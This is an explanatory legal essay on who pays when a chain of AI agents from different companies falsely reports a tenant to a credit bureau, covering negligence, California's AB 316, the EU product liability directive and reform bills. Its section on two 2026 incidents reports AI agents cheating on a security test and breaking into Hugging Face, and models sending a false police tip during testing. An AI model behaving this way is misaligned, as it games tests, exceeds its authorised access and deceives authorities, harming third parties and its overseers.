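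The full design has ten components, from the register to devices that carry authority between companies. The supercomputer simulations meant to test whether it reduces harm are still running. A smaller version seems more promising. It would require a company to register any agent that can affect outsiders, such as one that files credit reports, and to keep a contact who can stop the agent and correct its mistakes. Legislators would also have to give the register entry legal effect, for example by letting outsiders rely on the authority it shows unless they know it is wrong. This would settle more disputes over apparent authority than adding another signature to the token, but it would protect the bureau more than it would protect Tom, who doesn't see the entry before the report harms him.

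## Who is liable to the person harmed

Tom could learn from a register entry which companies ran the agents, but to recover his €6,000 he needs a claim in tort. Suppose a software firm developed B using a language model that it licenses from a large AI company. Tom then has four possible defendants: the letting agency, B's developer, the outside company that operates C, and the model's developer.

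The person harmed could sue for negligence by proving that a defendant was careless, or for product liability by proving that a product was defective, whether or not anyone was careless.

### What Tom must prove in negligence

The details vary between countries, but a negligence claim usually has five parts:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed Tom reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm.
- **Breach:** the defendant did not take that care.
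- **Causation:** with proper care, Tom would have had his loan.
- **Loss:** Tom suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.
- **Foreseeability:** a reasonable defendant would have expected this kind of harm.

California's general rule, cited in an analysis by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, is that people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". But Tom was not hurt and none of his property was damaged. Lawyers call a loss like his "pure economic loss", and courts in many countries are reluctant to make people pay strangers for it, partly because one mistake can cost many people money.

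Tom's claim is strongest against the letting agency, because it chose to report its tenants to a bureau that exists to inform lenders. His claim against the model's developer is the weakest, because the developer has never dealt with him and may not know that letting agencies use its model.

American courts sometimes decide whether there was a breach by using a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. With one wrong report in 200, the expected harm is €30 a report. A program that compares addresses would cost far less than that, so leaving it out looks careless.

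It is less clear whether C's operator was careless. If questioning every record would cut the error rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, it would prevent 0.004 × €6,000 = €24 of harm per report. The operator was careless if questioning a record costs €2, but not if it costs €40. These figures probably overstate the harm, because many tenants never apply for a loan while the wrong entry is on file.

| Defendant | What Tom would call careless | Its likely answer |
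|---|---|---|
| Letting agency | it let agents report people without comparing addresses | it bought a product sold for this job |
| B's developer | it sold an agent that may pick a person by name alone | it told customers to give each tenant a unique number |
| C's operator | it filed reports without a second identifier | the record looked complete, and C could not see the ledger |
| Model's developer | it knew that the model confuses similar records and gave no warning | B's developer chose how to use the model and should have tested it |

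Tom also has to prove that the lender would have approved the loan without the entry, which the lender's files may show. The lender's decision probably doesn't break the chain of causation, because lenders are supposed to rely on credit reports. Foreseeability should be even easier to prove. It only had to be foreseeable that a careless system might report the wrong person and lead a lender to refuse them credit, not that B would confuse these two men.

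In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should hold whoever deploys an AI agent responsible for it, as it would for a human agent. Otherwise companies could escape liability for mistakes by replacing employees with software. Schneier cites a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. That defence would be even weaker in Tom's case, since the bureau couldn't see the ledger and Tom didn't know about the report. But the ruling concerned a company's own publication, so it doesn't show how a court would treat a chain of several companies.

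### The defence that California removed

If Tom's case arose in California, the letting agency could not defend itself by arguing that B acted on its own. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, added by AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

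B's developer can't blame B's autonomy, but it can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected B to make this mistake. The section seems to stop a company only from blaming an AI that it developed, modified or used. C's operator did none of these with B, so it can apparently still argue that B caused the harm.

Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that AB 316 assumes a single AI system with an identifiable developer. When one agent picks another at runtime, nobody may have chosen the combination of agents that caused the harm, and a deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

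### Defective software in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still cover agents already in use by then, unless an update or the agent's own learning changes an agent so substantially that it counts as a new product.

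The new rules explicitly treat software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud. They treat the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable, even if it was not at fault, when its product causes damage because it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. This includes harm from unexpected behaviour if the manufacturer designed the product to be able to develop it.

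Tom's claim would still fail because his loss is purely economic, and the Directive does not impose liability for that alone. It covers death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. Tom could argue that B corrupted his credit file, but the bureau uses that file professionally. If the refusal had made him ill, he could claim for the illness and the losses that followed from it, but not for the loan, which he lost before he fell ill.

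A different mistake would give him a claim. Suppose the agents also control the heating, and Tom's namesake has moved out. B confuses the two men again, and C turns off the heating in Tom's flat instead of the empty one. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins €6,000 worth of Tom's furniture. The four companies would then be in these positions:

| Company | Liable under the Directive? |
|---|---|
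| B's developer | yes, if B was defective |
| Model's developer | yes, if the model was defective and made B defective, but not if the fault lay in B's design or in instructions from B's developer |
| C's operator | only if it counts as C's manufacturer and C was defective |
| Letting agency | only if it counts as a manufacturer, for example because it built B for its own use or substantially modified it |

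B's developer could also be liable for a defect in C if C counted as a component of B that the developer had agreed to include. Making B technically able to connect to other agents is not enough, so the developer would probably not be liable for C's defects if B found C by itself through A2A. Srinivasan sees a similar difficulty with the American rules on component parts, which assume that the manufacturer chose the parts in advance.

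Tom would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once he has enough evidence to make his claim plausible, he can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, including new documents that the defendant has to compile from its records. If the defendant fails to disclose this evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, for instance because it lacks legally required logging.

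If the technical complexity of the case still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, Tom would have to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely. He wouldn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, and a good log would be an obvious way to do it.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have been more useful to Tom because it covered claims based on fault, such as his negligence claim. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on it, and the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records its official withdrawal in October 2025. EU liability law therefore gives a tenant with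 wet furniture more help with evidence than it gives someone who has lost a loan.

Data protection law may be Tom's best route in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and lets people claim compensation for financial losses that result from a breach. The European Parliament and Council did not change that right. Tom would still have to prove the breach and his loss, but not that B was a defective product.

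### Who pays when one company cannot

Suppose a court assigns 30% of the fault to the letting agency, 50% to B's developer and 20% to C's operator, and clears the model's developer. These percentages are judgements about fault, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, which need not add up to 1. Suppose also that C's operator is insolvent and can pay nothing.

Under several liability, each company owes Tom only its own share. He gets €1,800 from the letting agency and €3,000 from B's developer, and never recovers the other €1,200. Under joint and several liability, each company owes him the whole €6,000, although he can't collect it more than once. He could demand all of it from the letting agency and leave the agency to recover what it can from the others through a claim for contribution.

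If the agency pays Tom in full, it can claim €3,000 from B's developer. Depending on the legal system, either the agency bears the missing €1,200 alone or the two solvent companies split it in proportion to their fault. If they split it, the ratio is 30 to 50, so the agency pays €450 and B's developer pays €750.

| Rule | Letting agency finally pays | B's developer finally pays | Tom goes without |
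|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | €1,800 | €3,000 | €1,200 |
| Joint and several, agency covers the missing share | €3,000 | €3,000 | nothing |
| Joint and several, solvent companies split the missing share | €2,250 | €3,750 | nothing |

Joint and several liability can be harsh, because a company with 5% of the fault might have to pay everything if the others are bankrupt. But otherwise Tom would bear the missing share, and he had no say in who handled his data. The companies chose to do business through a chain of agents and could have checked their partners' finances. The Directive adopts joint and several liability for companies that are liable under it for the same damage.

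### Contracts and insurance between the companies

Companies can rearrange these costs by contract. If B's developer has capped its liability to customers at €1,000, the letting agency might recover only €1,000 instead of €3,000 after paying Tom. An indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover another's losses, can shift even more. If the agency had promised to indemnify B's developer, it could end up paying the whole €6,000, even though the court put the agency's fault at 30%. An indemnity from C's operator would now be almost worthless.

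None of these terms should reduce what Tom can claim, because he never agreed to them. The Directive makes this explicit for the claims it covers. It does allow a manufacturer to agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose software it uses as a component. This protects the small company, and the injured person can still claim from either one.

Large developers may have the bargaining power to push liability onto their customers. Model legislation from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would void contracts that force others to indemnify a developer of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. If the model's developer in Tom's case were a frontier developer, it could not use its standard terms to make a letting agency pay for the model's failures.

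Liability insurance can cover a claim that an insolvent company cannot pay. If C's operator had such insurance, its insurer might still pay the €1,200. However, the policy might require the operator to bear the first €2,000 of any claim, and then the insurer would pay nothing. The letting agency could have made suitable insurance a condition of the contract with C's operator, but only if somebody had looked at that contract before B passed on the work.

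Insurers also have to consider how many customers use the same agent. If 500 letting agencies use B, a single flaw could produce hundreds of claims at once. The Directive requires the Commission's future reviews to cover the availability of product liability insurance, so legislators don't seem to assume that insurers will offer it.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI tried to cheat on a security test, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports that this surprised the agents' creators. OpenAI had delegated the test to the agents, but Hugging Face had not authorized them to enter its systems, so no chain of delegated authority could have made the break-in permissible.

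OpenAI appears to have been the developer, deployer and user, so a court would not have to divide the fault among them. Even so, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear answer in August. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent. Stanciuc cites the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable.

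If that warning includes civil claims, it seems too strong. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was careless in containing the agents during its security test. In a California court, OpenAI could not use the agents' autonomy as a defense, though it could argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. Unforeseeability would be harder to argue after a second, similar incident.

The other incident resembles Tom's case more closely. In October, as Stanciuc reports, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The police, like the credit bureau, can receive a correctly formatted submission without knowing whether it is true. If they arrested someone because of such a tip, that person would be in Tom's position.

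If a false tip harms nobody, nobody can claim much in negligence, but the company may still have to answer for it. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's AI task force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility".

Both incidents began in one company's own testing, so neither shows how courts would divide liability when agents from several companies contribute to a harm.

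### Proposals for chains that cross companies

Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose among joint and several liability, proportional shares, and a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility. Under that presumption, Tom could claim from A's developer without first working out what went wrong between B and C. A's developer would then have a strong reason to make sure the chain kept good records.

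A did nothing obviously wrong, so its developer could probably rebut the presumption by showing that A passed on the correct limits and that B confused the tenants. Tom would then have to start over, perhaps a year later. It may also be unclear which agent is the orchestrator, since B in turn delegated work to C.

It would be better to apply the presumption to the company that deployed the orchestrator, which here is the letting agency. The agency decided to report tenants and chose what evidence to require, and it has contracts through which it can recover money from the others. Tom also knows who it is. This fits Schneier's view that companies should answer for the agents they deploy. But the presumption would help Tom little if the deployer were too small to pay and had no insurance.

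Proportional shares are fairer to the companies, but without joint liability they give the solvent companies a reason to blame the insolvent one. If the letting agency and B's developer persuade the court to raise the share of C's insolvent operator from 20% to 40%, Tom's unrecovered loss doubles from €1,200 to €2,400. To prevent that, he would have to defend the operator against the other companies' accusations, even though it can't pay him.

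A model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) avoids this by combining the two approaches. Developers, distributors and deployers could each owe the injured person the full amount, but each company's final share would depend on how much it contributed to the harm. The bill would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Using a model to build an office agent like B is foreseeable, so the model's developer would probably remain a possible defendant.

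Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes a separate bill that would impose it on frontier developers without requiring proof of a defect either, but only for catastrophic harms, which would not include a lost loan. A draft bill from Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives, is closer to what Tom needs. As Stanciuc describes it, the bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

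The draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan US proposal on frontier models, would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Tom is a third party, and nobody intended the report on him. But the agency intended its agents to file reports, so a court would have to decide whether a mistake in carrying out an ordered task counts as an "unintended action".

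*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises civil penalties, which normally go to the government and not to the injured person. The proposal would also let states adopt stronger protections. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

Strict liability is most convincing where the developer controls the danger. A developer can limit a model's ability to break into computers, for example, but it can't make a letting agency compare addresses. If the developer had to pay for every customer's mistakes, careful customers would pay higher prices to cover careless ones.

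Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whose work Farrar describes, would instead classify AI systems by how risky they are and whether someone can be held responsible for them. They compare the categories to how medieval English law treated dogs, foxes and wolves. B would resemble an owned dog, so B's owner would have to correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harmed.

Delegation records would have a different use under each rule.

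| Rule | What Tom would need to show | What delegation records could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption against the orchestrator's developer | the chain wrongly reported him, and who developed its orchestrator | which agent started the chain, and where the false record first appeared |
| Proportional shares | what each company did, and how careless it was | who passed what to whom, but not what each company should have checked |
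| Strict liability for developers | a particular company's AI system caused the loss | which system acted, and who developed it |

The records could do this only if they covered more than grants of authority. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every handover showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Dividing liability in proportion to fault depends most on such logs, because without them a court has little basis for setting each party's share.

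*Catastrophic Liability (2025)* argues that transparency reduces liability for responsible developers, though companies may worry that detailed logs would help the people who sue them. The argument is plausible, but it depends on what the log contains. A log would be the letting agency's best defence if it showed that B compared the addresses, but Tom's best evidence if it showed that B didn't.

### Whether a valid chain should excuse anyone

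C's operator could point out that C held a valid credential, stayed within its limit of ten and filed exactly what B sent. This is some evidence of reasonable care and might lead a court to reduce the operator's share, but it should not be a complete excuse. The credential allowed C to report tenants in arrears, and Tom's complaint is that nobody confirmed that he was in arrears.

A valid chain tends to count against the letting agency, because it proves that the agency authorised the reporting and let its agents pass the work on. If a valid chain excused the delegator, a company could escape liability by issuing its credentials correctly and checking nothing else.

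The credit bureau has the best case for relying on the chain, because it received a properly authorised report and could not see the ledger. That case weakens once Tom disputes the entry, because proof that C had permission to file the report doesn't rebut evidence that the report is false.

An invalid chain of authority doesn't automatically determine who is liable either. Suppose Tom's report had been C's eleventh. C would have had no authority to file it, but the ten-report limit wasn't meant to prevent mistaken identity, and the report would have been just as wrong if it had been C's tenth. C's operator should pay more only if exceeding the limit made the mistake more likely or more harmful.

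If a thief had used C's token to report Tom, the letting agency should be liable only for any carelessness of its own, but a manufacturer whose defective security let the thief in would have a weaker defence. Where the Directive applies, as it would to Tom's ruined furniture, the thief's part in the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.
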